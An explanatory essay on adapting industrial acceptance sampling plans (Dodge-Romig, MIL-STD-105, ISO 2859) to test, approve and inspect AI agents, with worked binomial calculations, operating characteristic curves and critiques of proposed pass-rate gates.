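# Manufacturing acceptance sampling as a template for approving AI agents

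## How a sampling plan decides, and what approving an agent means

Acceptance sampling is a statistical method for deciding whether to accept a batch of goods without testing all of it. An inspector tests a random sample and accepts the batch if the number of defective items in the sample stays within an agreed limit. Engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the method in the 1920s, the American armed services adopted it before and during the Second World War, and manufacturers still use it on parts they buy from suppliers. Organisations that want to hand work to AI agents now face a similar decision. They can watch an agent do some tasks, and must then decide whether to let it do the rest.

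An AI agent is a program built around a large language model that carries out a job in steps. It reads something from its surroundings, reasons about it, acts through a tool such as a database query or a file edit, reads the result, and continues. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) describes this loop, which can run to hundreds of steps, and uses a bank's loan approvals as an example of work an organisation might give to an agent. Two runs on the same loan application can differ in their steps and their result because the model's output is partly random, so one good demonstration is weak evidence that the agent will do the job well.

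The bank tests and approves the model, prompts, tools, permissions and surrounding software together as an *agent configuration*. Approval means letting that configuration act on real applications within stated permissions, with a person reviewing only some decisions. The pre-deployment checklist of Huo and colleagues includes acceptance criteria that describe the distribution of outcomes over many runs, a full trial in a copy of the production environment, and rollback procedures. It doesn't specify how many runs to observe or how many failures to tolerate, the two numbers that make up a sampling plan. The same article reports that no widely accepted standard exists for when an agent has had enough testing. To use a sampling plan, the bank has to divide the agent's work into *tasks*, each a bounded piece of work that stands in for one manufactured item, and count a task as a *failure* when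 its outcome breaks a stated requirement.

Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, the founding paper of the field, pointed out that anyone who adopts sampling has already accepted that the product need not conform completely. Likewise, an organisation that approves an agent on a sample has accepted that some tasks will fail, so it cannot call the approval risk-free. It still has to state what share of tasks it will allow to fail.

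### From telephone parts to munitions

Harold Dodge and Harry Romig worked for the Bell System, which bought and made telephone equipment in very large quantities. In their 1929 paper, they wrote that only the least amount of inspection that serves the purpose can be justified. In *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941), they published ready-made plans and dated the underlying ideas to 1924 and 1927.

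Acceptance sampling was in use before the Second World War. Bell had by then used its plans extensively for years, and the textbook chapter *Introduction Historical Background* places sampling at the Army's Picatinny Arsenal as early as 1934. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a page in the statistics handbook of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead says that the American military first applied the method to bullets during the war. The war did spread the method, through Army Ordnance tables of 1942 that later grew into a military standard. Bullets are also the clearest example of why sampling is needed, because an inspector who test-fired every round would have none left to ship.

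Under the Bell procedure for telephone parts, inspectors who found too many defects in a sample inspected every remaining piece in the batch and repaired or replaced the bad ones. The 1941 tables therefore assume that inspection leaves a piece intact. Inspectors cannot check every cartridge in a batch this way, because testing a cartridge uses it up. Testing does not use up an agent, but the bank cannot check every remaining task before launch, because those tasks do not exist yet. It can only launch the agent, refuse it, or send the configuration back for changes and test it again.

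### The terms of a plan

A *lot* is a collection of items that the inspector accepts or rejects as a whole. Dodge and Romig wanted the items in a lot to come from a common source and, as far as anyone could judge, from the same manufacturing conditions. An hour's or a day's output from a conveyor line might qualify. The inspector draws a random sample of *n* items, the *sample size*, from a lot of *N* items, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than *c* failures, the *acceptance number*. The pair (*n*, *c*) is the *sampling plan*.

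A sampling plan is designed around two failure rates. The *acceptable quality level*, or AQL, is the worst average failure rate that the parties regard as satisfactory in a continuing series of lots; later standards call it the "acceptance quality limit". The *limiting quality*, or lot tolerance percent defective, is a failure rate so high that the plan should rarely accept a lot that has it. If a lot's failure rate falls between the two, neither accepting nor rejecting it would be much of a mistake.

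*Producer's risk* is the probability of rejecting work whose failure rate is satisfactory, and *consumer's risk* is the probability of accepting work at the limiting quality. For an agent, the producer is the team or vendor that built the configuration, and the consumer is whoever bears the consequences of its output. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* gives typical values from 0.01 to 0.2 for both risks. The textbook chapter *Attribute Sampling Plans* treats 5% for the producer and 10% for the consumer as customary. Dodge and Romig also built a 10% consumer's risk into their tables, because they had found it most useful in practice. The 10% figure has no deeper justification, and its usefulness for telephone parts is not a reason for a bank to adopt it for loans.

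### The probability of acceptance

Suppose that a configuration fails a share *p* of the tasks it could meet, and that the tester draws *n* of them independently. Each drawn task fails with probability *p* and succeeds with probability 1 − *p*. Any particular sequence of results with *k* failures in it then has probability *p*<sup>*k*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*k*</sup>. The *k* failures can fall among the *n* tasks in "*n* choose *k*" different ways, so multiplying by that number gives the probability of exactly *k* failures. The plan accepts if *k* is 0, 1, and so on up to *c*. Adding those cases gives the probability of acceptance:

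$$P_a(p)=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

Under a plan with *n* = 125 and *c* = 3, an agent is tested on 125 tasks and approved if it fails no more than three. At a true failure rate of 1%, the probability of no failures is 0.99<sup>125</sup>, or 0.2847, and the probability of exactly one is 125 × 0.01 × 0.99<sup>124</sup>, or 0.3595. There are 7,750 ways to place two failures among the 125 tasks and 317,750 ways to place three, which gives probabilities of 0.2251 and 0.0932. Adding all four gives a 96.3% chance of approval. The same calculation at higher failure rates gives the following results.

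| True failure rate | No failures | One | Two | Three | Probability of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2847 | 0.3595 | 0.2251 | 0.0932 | 96.3% |
| 3% | 0.0222 | 0.0858 | 0.1646 | 0.2087 | 48.1% |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.0108 | 0.0353 | 0.0761 | 12.4% |

The plan's *operating characteristic curve*, or OC curve, plots the last column against the first for every possible failure rate. (The textbook *Statistical Quality Control* traces the name to Colonel H. H. Zornig of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories; Bell's engineers had called it a probability of acceptance curve.) Under this plan, the chance of approval is 76% at a failure rate of 2%, 50% at about 2.9%, and 26% at 4%. If the bank sets its AQL at 1% and its limiting quality at 5%, the producer's risk is 3.7% and the consumer's risk is 12.4%, slightly above the customary 10%.

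The curve shows the effect of the acceptance number. Many people's first instinct is to allow no failures, which *Statistical Quality Control* attributes to the illusion that a perfect sample means a perfect lot. With 125 tasks and *c* = 0, a configuration that fails only 1% of the time would pass just 28% of the time. A test of 41 tasks with no failures allowed would still reject that configuration about a third of the time. Its consumer's risk is 12.2% at a 5% failure rate, practically the same as for 125 tasks with three failures allowed. The 84 extra tasks in the larger plan therefore barely change the consumer's risk, but they make a good configuration less likely to be rejected by chance.

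Dodge and Romig handled this trade-off by calculating which plan requires the least inspection on average. For lots of 1,000 pieces, a limiting quality of 3% and a consumer's risk of 10%, they listed plans that give the consumer the same protection, ranging from 75 pieces with no defects allowed to 325 pieces with six allowed. When the usual defect rate is 0.45%, the smallest sample fails good lots 28.7% of the time. Inspectors must then check the rest of each failed lot, which raises the average to 340 pieces inspected per lot. The largest sample almost never fails a good lot but requires 325 inspections every time. The plan with the least inspection samples 170 pieces and allows two defects, for an average of 205 pieces inspected. People approving an agent cannot use this calculation directly, because they have no remaining pieces to inspect. They would have to estimate the delay and rework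 caused by a wrongful refusal and weigh that against the work of running and judging more test tasks.

On the OC curve, a consumer's risk of 12.4% is the chance that a bad configuration passes the test, not the share of approved configurations that are bad. In 1929, Dodge and Romig separated the chance that a producer submits a bad lot from the chance that the inspector passes it once submitted. They based their plan on the second alone because the first depends on a producer's record, which may not hold. If every submitted configuration fails either 1% or 5% of the time, and half are of the worse kind, about 11% of those that pass the 125-task test will be bad. If nine in ten are of the worse kind, the share rises to 54%, even though the plan and the consumer's risk are unchanged.

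For a similar reason, a pass does not establish a configuration's true failure rate. Three failures in 125, an observed rate of 2.4%, is enough for approval, but a configuration with a true rate of 5% would do that well or better about one time in eight. In Dodge and Romig's scheme, the inspector uses the count to decide what to do with the lot, not to estimate its quality.

### Why the size of the lot hardly matters

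The binomial sum contains no *N*. It treats each draw as leaving the odds unchanged for the next one, which is right for an endless supply of items and slightly wrong for a finite lot, where every defective item that the inspector removes leaves one fewer to find. If a lot of *N* items contains exactly *D* failures, the probability of acceptance follows the hypergeometric formula, which counts the possible samples directly:

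$$P_a=\sum_{k=0}^{c}\frac{\binom{D}{k}\binom{N-D}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The numerator counts the samples that contain *k* of the *D* failures and *n* − *k* of the sound items, and the denominator counts all samples of size *n*. For a sample of 125 from a lot of 1,000, the formula gives acceptance probabilities of 97.3%, 47.1% and 10.8% at failure rates of 1%, 3% and 5%. These are within two percentage points of the binomial figures, even though the sample is an eighth of the lot. For a lot of 10,000, the probability at a 5% failure rate is 12.2%, almost the same as the binomial figure.

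A bigger lot doesn't need a proportionally bigger sample. If the buyer inspects 20 pieces and allows no defects, a 5% defective lot of 1,000 passes 35.5% of the time, against 35.8% for a lot of infinite size. People tend to assume otherwise, and before statistical plans became common, buyers often specified a fixed percentage, such as a tenth of each lot with no defects allowed. *Statistical Quality Control* calculates how that rule treats lots that are 4% defective. A lot of 50 passes 81% of the time, a lot of 100 passes 65% of the time, a lot of 200 passes 42% of the time, and a lot of 1,000 passes less than 2% of the time. Larger lots fail more often because the sample grows from five pieces to a hundred, which gives the producer a strong reason to ship in small lots.

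A sample's ability to distinguish good lots from bad ones depends on how many items are inspected, because each item is a chance to find a failure. Twenty items give twenty chances, whatever the size of the lot. Lot size starts to matter when the sample is a large part of the lot.

Testing an agent on 125 tasks gives the same OC curve whether the bank expects a thousand loan applications or a million. But the number of failures the bank has agreed to tolerate grows with volume. At a 1% failure rate, it is ten for a thousand applications and ten thousand for a million. A bank that expects a million may well want a lower AQL, which requires a larger sample.

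### One lot, or the process behind it

The hypergeometric and binomial formulas apply to different cases. Suppose the agent has already handled 1,000 applications, and a reviewer samples 125 of them to decide whether the bank can rely on the whole set. The verdict covers only those 1,000 applications, of which a fixed number were handled wrongly. Statisticians call the curve for this case *type A*. *Types of Sampling Plans*, in the manual for the SAS statistics package, ties type A to a single finite lot and the hypergeometric formula. In *type B*, the sample stands for a series of lots, or for the process that makes the items, and is used to judge the proportion of failures that the process produces. The binomial formula applies here, and for a process under statistical control it is exact in principle rather than an approximation.

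Approving an agent before launch is a type B decision. The applications it will handle have not arrived yet, so there is no *D* to count and no *N* to draw from. The 125 test tasks are evidence about the agent's tendency to fail.

Dodge and Romig designed their sampling plans mainly to sort good lots from bad ones. The plans use both kinds of curve, since they computed the consumer's risk for a finite lot but the producer's risk for an unlimited supply of product of the usual quality. The consumer's protection therefore applied to the particular lot being inspected, and it held even if the factory's quality later fell, because the next lot would get its own sample. Someone who approves an agent only once, before launch, has no later samples to rely on, so the protection lasts only while the agent's failure rate stays where it was during the test.

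Dodge and Romig called product that meets this condition "uniform", meaning that the probability of a defect stays constant at some definite value. An agent's failure rate can change because someone changes its configuration or because its tasks change. Some sound engineering advice makes configuration changes routine. Huo and colleagues recommend in their checklist that organisations periodically update an agent's prompt, memory or tools with lessons from its past runs. The updated agent may well be better, but nobody has sampled it, and the 96% and the 12% apply to the previous configuration.

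### What the arithmetic assumes

The calculations above hold only if selection is random. For a finished lot, Dodge and Romig's ideal was to number a chip for every piece, mix the chips in a bowl, and draw. An agent's future tasks can't be listed and numbered this way, so the tester needs a description of which tasks will come and how often, which engineers call an operational profile, and has to draw from that. If the draws are random and independent, the formula still holds when some tasks are easy and others hard, because *p* is the chance that a task picked at random will fail.

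The number of independent draws matters, and it can be smaller than the number of runs. A team might write 25 test tasks and run each five times to reach 125. In the extreme case, the agent always passes or always fails a given task. A single bad task then produces five failures, enough to reject the configuration, so the agent must pass all 25 tasks to be accepted. At a 5% failure rate, the probability of that is 0.95<sup>25</sup>, or 28%. The consumer's risk has more than doubled, although the number of runs is unchanged. Real agents fall between this case and full independence, since their results on the same task vary from run to run.

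The arithmetic also assumes that every verdict is correct. The 1941 tables assume an inspection that "never overlooks a defect", which is a reasonable simplification when checking a steel pin with a gauge. It is harder to tell whether a loan decision broke the bank's policy, and the *judge* (the person, program or model that decides whether a tested task failed) will sometimes get it wrong. If the judge misses two in every five failures, a configuration that fails 5% of its tasks appears to fail only 3%, and its chance of approval rises from 12% to 48%. The judge can also hurt the producer by failing good work. If 2% of good work is wrongly failed, a configuration that truly fails 1% of its tasks sees its chance of approval fall from 96% to about 49%.

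Finally, the items must not react to inspection. A steel pin has the same diameter in the gauge as in the machine, but an agent responds to its surroundings, and a test environment may differ from production in ways that affect what it does. The plan measures only the failure rate in testing. If an agent fails 1% of its tasks in testing and 5% in service, the 125-task plan will approve it 96% of the time, and a plan twice as large, with six failures allowed in 250 tasks, would approve it even more often.

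## A 95% pass-rate gate for enterprise agents

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes a "simulation gate" for approving agents in regulated industries. Before deployment, the agent works through a set of simulated tasks, or scenarios, and a language model judges each result. The gate approves an agent that passes at least 95% of its scenarios and rejects one that passes fewer than 80%. An agent in between receives a conditional verdict, which means an authorised person must review the agent before it can go into production.

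The verdict goes into a signed certificate for one version of the agent's code and model, and any change to either voids the certificate. The gate is still a proposed design, and Tuan founded the company whose platform would run it. Tuan and Sanyal describe the 95% and 80% thresholds as illustrative because they have not calibrated them against incidents in real deployments. No agent in their pilot study reached 95%.

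### How the scenarios are produced

The scenarios come from an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts, rules and measures. For each regulation, a language model writes at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should catch a violation. If the rule sets a numerical limit, such as the $10,000 threshold for reporting cash transactions in the United States, the model adds cases just above and below it. The model also writes calculation tasks based on the industry's business metrics, and scenarios meant to trick the agent into misusing each action it is allowed to take.

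The pilot compared this method with three others: giving the model only the agent's role and industry, crossing a set of user personas with scenario categories, and supplying loose passages of text from the ontology. It covered fintech, insurance and healthcare in the United States, and banking and insurance in Vietnam. Each method produced three suites of 30 scenarios for each setting, so the total of 60 suites and 1,800 scenarios is spread across four methods and five settings.

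On average, the ontology suites covered 48.3% of a checklist of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1% for the persona suites. The ontology suites' lead over the other two methods was too small to be statistically reliable. Tuan and Sanyal also planted 25 faults in agents' instructions. Running the ontology suites exposed 40% of these faults, while the other methods exposed between 48% and 57%. When two other models wrote the ontology suites, the suites exposed 51% and 56%. An agent could therefore pass 95% of such a suite and still have many undetected faults. The proposed certificate requires suites to cover 95% of the applicable regulations, about twice what the pilot achieved.

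Deliberately chosen scenarios can still be useful. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent at a Vietnamese bank that handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list. The gate then flagged a faulty rule that dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. But a suite built to find such faults is not a random sample of the bank's work, so the agent's pass rate on it may differ from its pass rate in service. The calculations below treat the scenarios as independent random draws, an assumption that favors the gate.

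### What the threshold leaves out

The gate fixes only the ratio of the acceptance number to the sample size. Tuan and Sanyal say that agents with more autonomy should face more scenarios and a higher threshold, but they leave engineers to choose the numbers. The binomial formula shows how much those numbers affect an agent's chance of passing.

| Scenarios | Failures allowed | Approval at a 2% failure rate | At 5% | At 10% |
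|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 0 | 68% | 38% | 14% |
| 20 | 1 | 94% | 74% | 39% |
| 30 | 1 | 88% | 55% | 18% |
| 200 | 10 | 99.7% | 58% | 0.8% |

With 20 scenarios, an agent that fails a tenth of its tasks passes the gate 39% of the time. With 200 scenarios, it passes less than 1% of the time. The producer's risk and the consumer's risk therefore depend on the number of scenarios as well as the 95% rule.

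In a small suite, adding one scenario can also sharply change how strict the gate is, because failures come in whole numbers. A suite of 19 allows no failures, since 18 passes out of 19 is only 94.7%. A suite of 20 allows one, which nearly triples the chance that the agent with a 10% failure rate passes. A developer who can choose the size of the suite can therefore make the test easier without changing the threshold.

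As the number of test scenarios grows, the chance of approving an agent that fails exactly 5% of its tasks approaches one half, because its observed pass rate is about as likely to fall above 95% as below. If the bank considers a 5% failure rate satisfactory, it will reject many satisfactory agents with this gate, however many scenarios it runs.

The conditional verdict catches some of the bad agents. In a 20-scenario test, the agent with a 10% failure rate receives a conditional verdict 57% of the time and an outright rejection only 4% of the time. With 200 scenarios, it receives a conditional verdict 99% of the time. The reviewer then decides whether it goes into production, and the calculation doesn't include the reviewer's chance of approving a bad agent.

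A 95% threshold can also be stricter in one gate than in another. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) gives 95% as an example threshold too, but has the agent attempt each scenario three to five times. Under its metric, pass^k, a scenario passes only if all *k* attempts succeed. If every attempt has the same independent 5% chance of failure, the agent passes a scenario 86% of the time with three attempts and 77% with five. To reach an expected score of 95%, it would need a failure rate per attempt of about 1.7% with three attempts, or 1% with five.

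A more elaborate score does not make up for a small test. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) combines evidence about an agent's behaviour, instructions, compliance and oversight into a score out of 100, with thresholds at 65 and 85. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the vendor ProofAgent.ai, checked the score against a separate test of ten turns for each of twelve configurations. Lower scores were almost perfectly associated with failure. But a configuration that fails 10% of its turns would complete ten independent turns without a failure 35% of the time, so each pass in that test is weak evidence.

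Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, report error rates by sample size for a gate that compares a new version of a document-answering system with the current one. They simulated a new version whose pass rate was five percentage points lower. A simple rule, which promotes any version that scores no more than three points below the current one, promoted the worse version 42% of the time with 20 test cases and 29% of the time with 200. Their more cautious rule reduced these figures to 33% and 22%, but it promoted an unchanged version only 51% of the time with 20 cases and 76% with 200, blocking the rest or sending them to review. They say that evaluation sets in their client work hold tens to a few hundred cases, so error rates of this size are realistic for such comparisons.

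### Designing a plan from two failure rates

NIST's *How do you Choose a Single Sampling Plan?* gives two common ways to choose *n* and *c*. One is to look them up in published tables. The other is to specify two points on the OC curve and solve for the plan that passes through them. For the second method, the bank chooses a satisfactory failure rate *p*<sub>1</sub> with a producer's risk *α*, and a limiting quality *p*<sub>2</sub> with a consumer's risk *β*. The plan must then meet two conditions:

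$$P_a(p_1)\ge 1-\alpha \qquad\text{and}\qquad P_a(p_2)\le \beta$$

The conditions are inequalities because *n* and *c* are whole numbers, and a plan can rarely match both risks exactly.

Suppose the bank considers a 2% failure rate satisfactory and a 10% rate unacceptable, and accepts the customary 5% risk of rejecting a satisfactory agent and 10% risk of approving an unacceptable one. It can start by allowing no failures and find the smallest sample that would approve an agent with a 10% failure rate no more than 10% of the time. It then checks how often that plan would approve an agent with a 2% failure rate. If that is less than 95% of the time, the bank allows one more failure and repeats the search.

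| Failures allowed | Smallest sample | Approval at a 10% failure rate | Approval at a 2% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 9.8% | 64.1% |
| 1 | 38 | 9.5% | 82.4% |
| 2 | 52 | 9.7% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 65 | 9.96% | 95.9% |

The search stops at 65 scenarios with three failures allowed. A 95% threshold produces the same plan for a suite of 65, because an agent that passes 62 has a pass rate of 95.4% and one that passes 61 has 93.8%. The bank could keep the threshold and would know both risks if it fixed the suite at that size.

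Changing the risks or the failure rates changes the plan. Ng's *Designing Attribute Acceptance Sampling Plans* uses the same two failure rates but a consumer's risk of 15%, which can be met with 59 scenarios and three failures allowed. Moving the failure rates closer together requires far more scenarios. If the bank wants to approve an agent with a 5% failure rate at least 95% of the time, and still limit an agent with a 10% failure rate to a 10% chance of approval, it needs 233 scenarios with 17 failures allowed, which makes the pass mark 92.7%. The bank has to set the mark below 95% to reliably approve agents with a true pass rate of 95%, because chance will often pull their scores below that rate.

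### Repeated submission

All these risks apply to a single test. A team whose agent fails will usually change something and submit it again, and the change may not have helped. If the agent still fails 10% of its tasks and each attempt uses 20 fresh scenarios, the chance of at least one approval in three independent attempts is

$$1-(1-0.392)^3\approx 0.77$$

This can happen even if the team doesn't cheat. The 65-scenario plan is less prone to it, but the unimproved agent would still pass at least once in three attempts 27% of the time, and at least once in ten attempts 65% of the time.

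Reusing the old scenarios doesn't solve the problem, because a developer who has seen which ones failed can fix those cases without improving the agent's work in general. *AgentDevel* (2026), a method for agents that revise themselves, tests each release candidate on the same development set that guided the revisions. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* keeps past failures in a permanent test set so that developers notice if an old fault returns. Such tests can catch known faults, but passing them is weak evidence that the agent can handle tasks the developer has not seen.

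Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, sets a limit on false acceptance across a whole campaign of submissions, in which agents propose changes to their own prompts, memory or tools. A tester freezes each proposed version and runs it alongside the current one on fresh tasks. An update passes the statistical test only if a cautious lower estimate of its improvement exceeds a minimum and no protected ability falls too far below that of a fixed reference version.

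The campaign has a total error budget *α*, say 5%, which Lonkar divides among the candidates in order. Candidate number *j* receives

$$\alpha_j=\frac{6\alpha}{\pi^2 j^2}$$

The series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … adds up to *π*<sup>2</sup>/6, so the shares add up to no more than *α* however many candidates are tested. The chance of at least one false acceptance is at most the sum of the chances for the individual candidates, so it stays within 5% for the whole campaign. The seventh candidate may be built on everything learned from the first six, provided its own test tasks are new. The count must never restart, because a team that could reset it after a rejection would get a new 5% budget each time.

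Later candidates need more testing because their shares are smaller. Lonkar calculates sample sizes for a campaign with three performance tests, where the true improvement exceeds the required minimum by 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below are for each test of each candidate.

| Candidate | Share of the 5% budget | Cases to compare versions | Cases to check the evaluator | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
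| 1st | 3.0% | 16,913 | 67,651 | 84,564 |
| 10th | 0.03% | 31,650 | 126,597 | 158,247 |
| 100th | 0.0003% | 46,386 | 185,543 | 231,929 |

The hundredth candidate's share is ten thousand times smaller than the first's, yet it needs fewer than three times as many cases. Even the first candidate needs many cases because Lonkar uses very conservative bounds, which hold for any distribution of scores within the permitted range. Four-fifths of the cases are used to compare the everyday evaluator with a more trusted procedure, such as human adjudication, because an update might score better merely by changing the agent's style.

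A bank that only counts passes and failures, and trusts its judge, could apply the same schedule with far fewer scenarios. Suppose it wants at most a 10% chance of ever approving an agent with a 10% failure rate, and at least a 95% chance of approving an agent with a 2% failure rate on each attempt. The first attempt needs 86 scenarios with four failures allowed, and the tenth needs 197 with seven allowed. Ten attempts would use more than a thousand fresh scenarios, compared with 65 for a single test with no protection against resubmission.

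Lonkar has tested the method only in simulation. In one set of 3,000 campaigns, each with ten candidates, the evaluator overrated every update by 0.25. The statistical test alone accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. Adding the evaluator check reduced that number to zero, but with 5,000 cases per sample it also led the test to reject about a third of the beneficial updates. When Lonkar drew the checking cases from a different population, where the evaluator was less biased, the test accepted a harmful update in every campaign.

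## Inspecting weekly batches of agent work with the MIL-STD-105 tables

A test before launch has to use stand-ins for the agent's future work. Once the agent is running, its owner can inspect a sample of each week's actual work. In *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output* (Pan, 2026), a practitioner's proposal rather than a study, the software engineer Tian Pan suggests doing this with the tables that manufacturers use to inspect batches of goods, which descend from an American military standard called MIL-STD-105. One of Pan's examples of a lot, or batch, is a week of pull requests from an agent that updates a company's software dependencies, the outside software that its programs rely on. A pull request is a proposed code change that someone can review before merging it.

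Pan first describes how teams review such work now. A team whose agents open forty pull requests in a week might read the six that touch payment code and merge most of the others once the automated checks pass. Pan objects that reviewers look at large or familiar changes and miss faults in small ones, and that a team that doesn't measure its review coverage would not notice if its failure rate doubled. Pan also cites a study of popular open-source projects in which 61% of agent-written pull requests had no recorded review. Reviewing a random tenth of everything would be an improvement, but the team would still need a rule for what to do when the sample contains faults.

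The proposal has more going for it than Pan's complaint about current practice. A finished batch meets several conditions that a test before launch cannot. The pull requests exist, so the team can number them and draw at random, without guessing what future tasks will look like. The agent did the work in production, which removes the gap between test and service. Another batch will follow next week, so a fall in quality will face a fresh sample. The military tables also never applied only to objects. In the last edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), the list of things to inspect includes services, data, records and administrative procedures. ("By attributes" means that each item simply passes or fails.)

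### Which edition is current

The Army Ordnance tables of 1942 grew into MIL-STD-105A, which the statistics reference site SQC Online dates to 1950. A multinational military working group that included Canada produced the fourth edition, the Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1963). The fifth edition, MIL-STD-105E, appeared in 1989.

The Department of Defense cancelled MIL-STD-105E on 27 February 1995. The cancellation notice, reproduced in EverySpec's *MIL-STD-105E (Notice 1), Military Standard* (1995), pointed future buyers to a non-government standard such as ANSI/ASQC Z1.4. ASTM's *Preservation of the Military Standards for Acceptance Sampling* traces the decision to a federal policy that agencies should prefer standards written by voluntary bodies. The tables survive in the American Society for Quality's *Sampling Procedures and Tables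 for Inspection by Attributes* (2003). Its foreword lists eight changes from the 1993 edition, including a new rule for discontinuing inspection, and says that nearly everything else in MIL-STD-105E remains.

Vandenbemden (2026) writes in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* that the 2003 edition, reaffirmed in 2018, is still the active American standard, and expects a revision to follow the new international one. Vandenbemden wrote in April that the international standard still needed corrections before publication, but ISO (2026) lists its third edition as published in January. A team starting today would choose between Z1.4-2003 and ISO 2859-1:2026. The lookups below use the 1989 tables.

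### Looking up a plan

Suppose a large company's agent opens 3,200 dependency updates in a week, and the company sets an AQL of 1%. The first table in the standard converts lot size into a code letter. Its columns are inspection levels, which set how much inspection to do for a given lot size. Level II is the normal choice, and at that level a lot of 1,201 to 3,200 items has the letter K. The second table, for single samples under normal inspection, gives a sample size of 125 for letter K and, at an AQL of 1%, an acceptance number of 3 and a rejection number of 4. This is the plan from the first section, which has a 96% chance of accepting a batch with a 1% failure rate and a 48% chance of accepting one with a 3% failure rate.

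One more update would move the lot to letter L, with a sample of 200 and five failures allowed. Lot size has almost no effect on how well a sample distinguishes good lots from bad ones, so the larger sample is a policy choice. The tables set a more discriminating test for larger lots because a mistake about one does more harm.

The business has to set the AQL. Pan suggests that a company might tolerate 4% for cosmetic faults in generated documentation but only 0.1% for incorrect refund decisions. For a batch of 500, the tables give a sample of 50 with five failures allowed at 4%, and a sample of 125 with none allowed at 0.1%. The Department of Defense also allows separate AQLs for different classes of defect in the same lot, so a reviewer could set a lower AQL for security faults than for untidy code.

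The tables are much less helpful for the forty pull requests in Pan's opening example. A lot of 26 to 50 items gets the letter D, which has no plan at an AQL of 1%. An arrow in the table points instead to a sample of 13 with no failures allowed, which is about a third of the batch. The batch still passes 45% of the time if two of the forty are faulty, and 19% of the time if four are. In Pan's illustration of a rejection, 50 pull requests are sampled from a batch of 90, for which the tables require only 13.

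Pan imagines a manager who can report an AQL of 1%, an observed failure rate of 0.4%, and the resulting chance that faults escape. One week's sample is too small to establish a failure rate of 0.4%. At that true rate, a sample of 125 contains half a failure on average, so the team would need about ten weeks of samples to find five. The chance that faults escape also can't be calculated from the AQL and the observed rate, because the chance of accepting a weekly batch depends on that batch's true failure rate.

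### The switching rules

The plan accepts work with a defect rate of three times the AQL almost half the time, which looks weak for a single batch. Its designers meant it to be part of a scheme in which the results for earlier batches determine how strict inspection is. Inspection begins at the normal level, and the Department of Defense gives these conditions for changing it.

| Change | Condition |
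|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two lots out of any five, or fewer, in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five lots in a row |
| Tightened to a complete stop | Rejections during a run of tightened inspection reach five in total |
| Normal to reduced | Inspectors have accepted the last ten lots, the failures in those samples stay within a tabulated limit, production is steady, and reduced inspection is considered desirable |
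| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one lot or get a borderline count, production becomes irregular, or other conditions warrant it |

Only a lot's first inspection counts toward the producer's record, so repairing and resubmitting a rejected lot does not improve that record. After a complete stop, sampling may resume only once the producer has taken corrective action, and it resumes at the tightened level.

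For letter K and an AQL of 1%, tightened inspection keeps the sample at 125 but lowers the acceptance number from three to two. At a 3% failure rate, this lowers the chance of acceptance from 48% to 27%. Reduced inspection cuts the sample to 50. The inspector accepts the lot and stays on reduced inspection if the sample has at most one failure, and rejects the lot if it has four or more. If it has two or three, the borderline count in the table above, the inspector accepts the lot but returns to normal inspection for the next one.

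The international version requires a running score of at least 30 for reduced inspection, instead of the count over ten lots, according to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*. The 2026 edition also adds skip-lot inspection, which accepts some lots without inspecting them. In the final draft from ISO, inspectors check two lots in every five, chosen at random, after ten lots with good results. The producer must also have a satisfactory quality assurance system.

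### Protection over a series of lots

Under the rules, a producer with a poor process will not stay on normal inspection for long. The table below shows how long, on average, a process with a constant failure rate takes to reach tightened inspection and then a complete stop. The calculation assumes large lots under letter K, no reduced inspection, and no repairs to the agent in the meantime.

| True failure rate | Accepted under normal inspection | Accepted under tightened inspection | Lots before tightening | Lots before a complete stop |
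|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 87% | 215 | about 6,900 |
| 2% | 76% | 54% | 10 | 25 |
| 3% | 48% | 27% | 4 | 11 |
| 5% | 12% | 5% | 2 | 8 |

An agent that fails 1% of its tasks could work under normal weekly inspection for four years before two chance rejections moved it to tightened inspection, and it would then return to normal inspection 97% of the time. An agent that fails 3% lasts about eleven weeks before being suspended. The scheme distinguishes the two agents far better than any single sample of 125 tasks could.

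Over those eleven weeks, inspectors still accept nearly four batches on average. Each contains about 96 faulty updates, so more than 300 get through before the rules stop the agent. The rules don't help a company with only one batch to judge. If it wants a 95% chance of accepting a 1% failure rate and only a 10% chance of accepting 3%, it needs a sample of about 390 with seven failures allowed, roughly three times the sample size the table gives.

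According to the American Society for Quality, an AQL applies only when a scheme has rules for switching and for discontinuing inspection, and the figure alone does not describe a consumer's protection on an individual lot. For an isolated lot, the Department of Defense says to choose a plan by consulting the operating characteristic curves. ISO covers plans based on the limiting quality in a separate part of its standard, ISO 2859-2. A team that copies the figures 125 and 3 from the table but not the switching rules therefore leaves out most of the protection.

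### When the agent changes faster than the record

All this requires many lots from one process. The introduction to ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) limits the scheme to a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, with each process treated separately. An agent with a new model or new instructions is arguably a new process. If the team updates the agent every month, each configuration produces about four weekly lots. A configuration that fails 3% of its tasks would then be due for replacement at about the time its record triggered tightened inspection, and its record would almost never lead to a complete stop.

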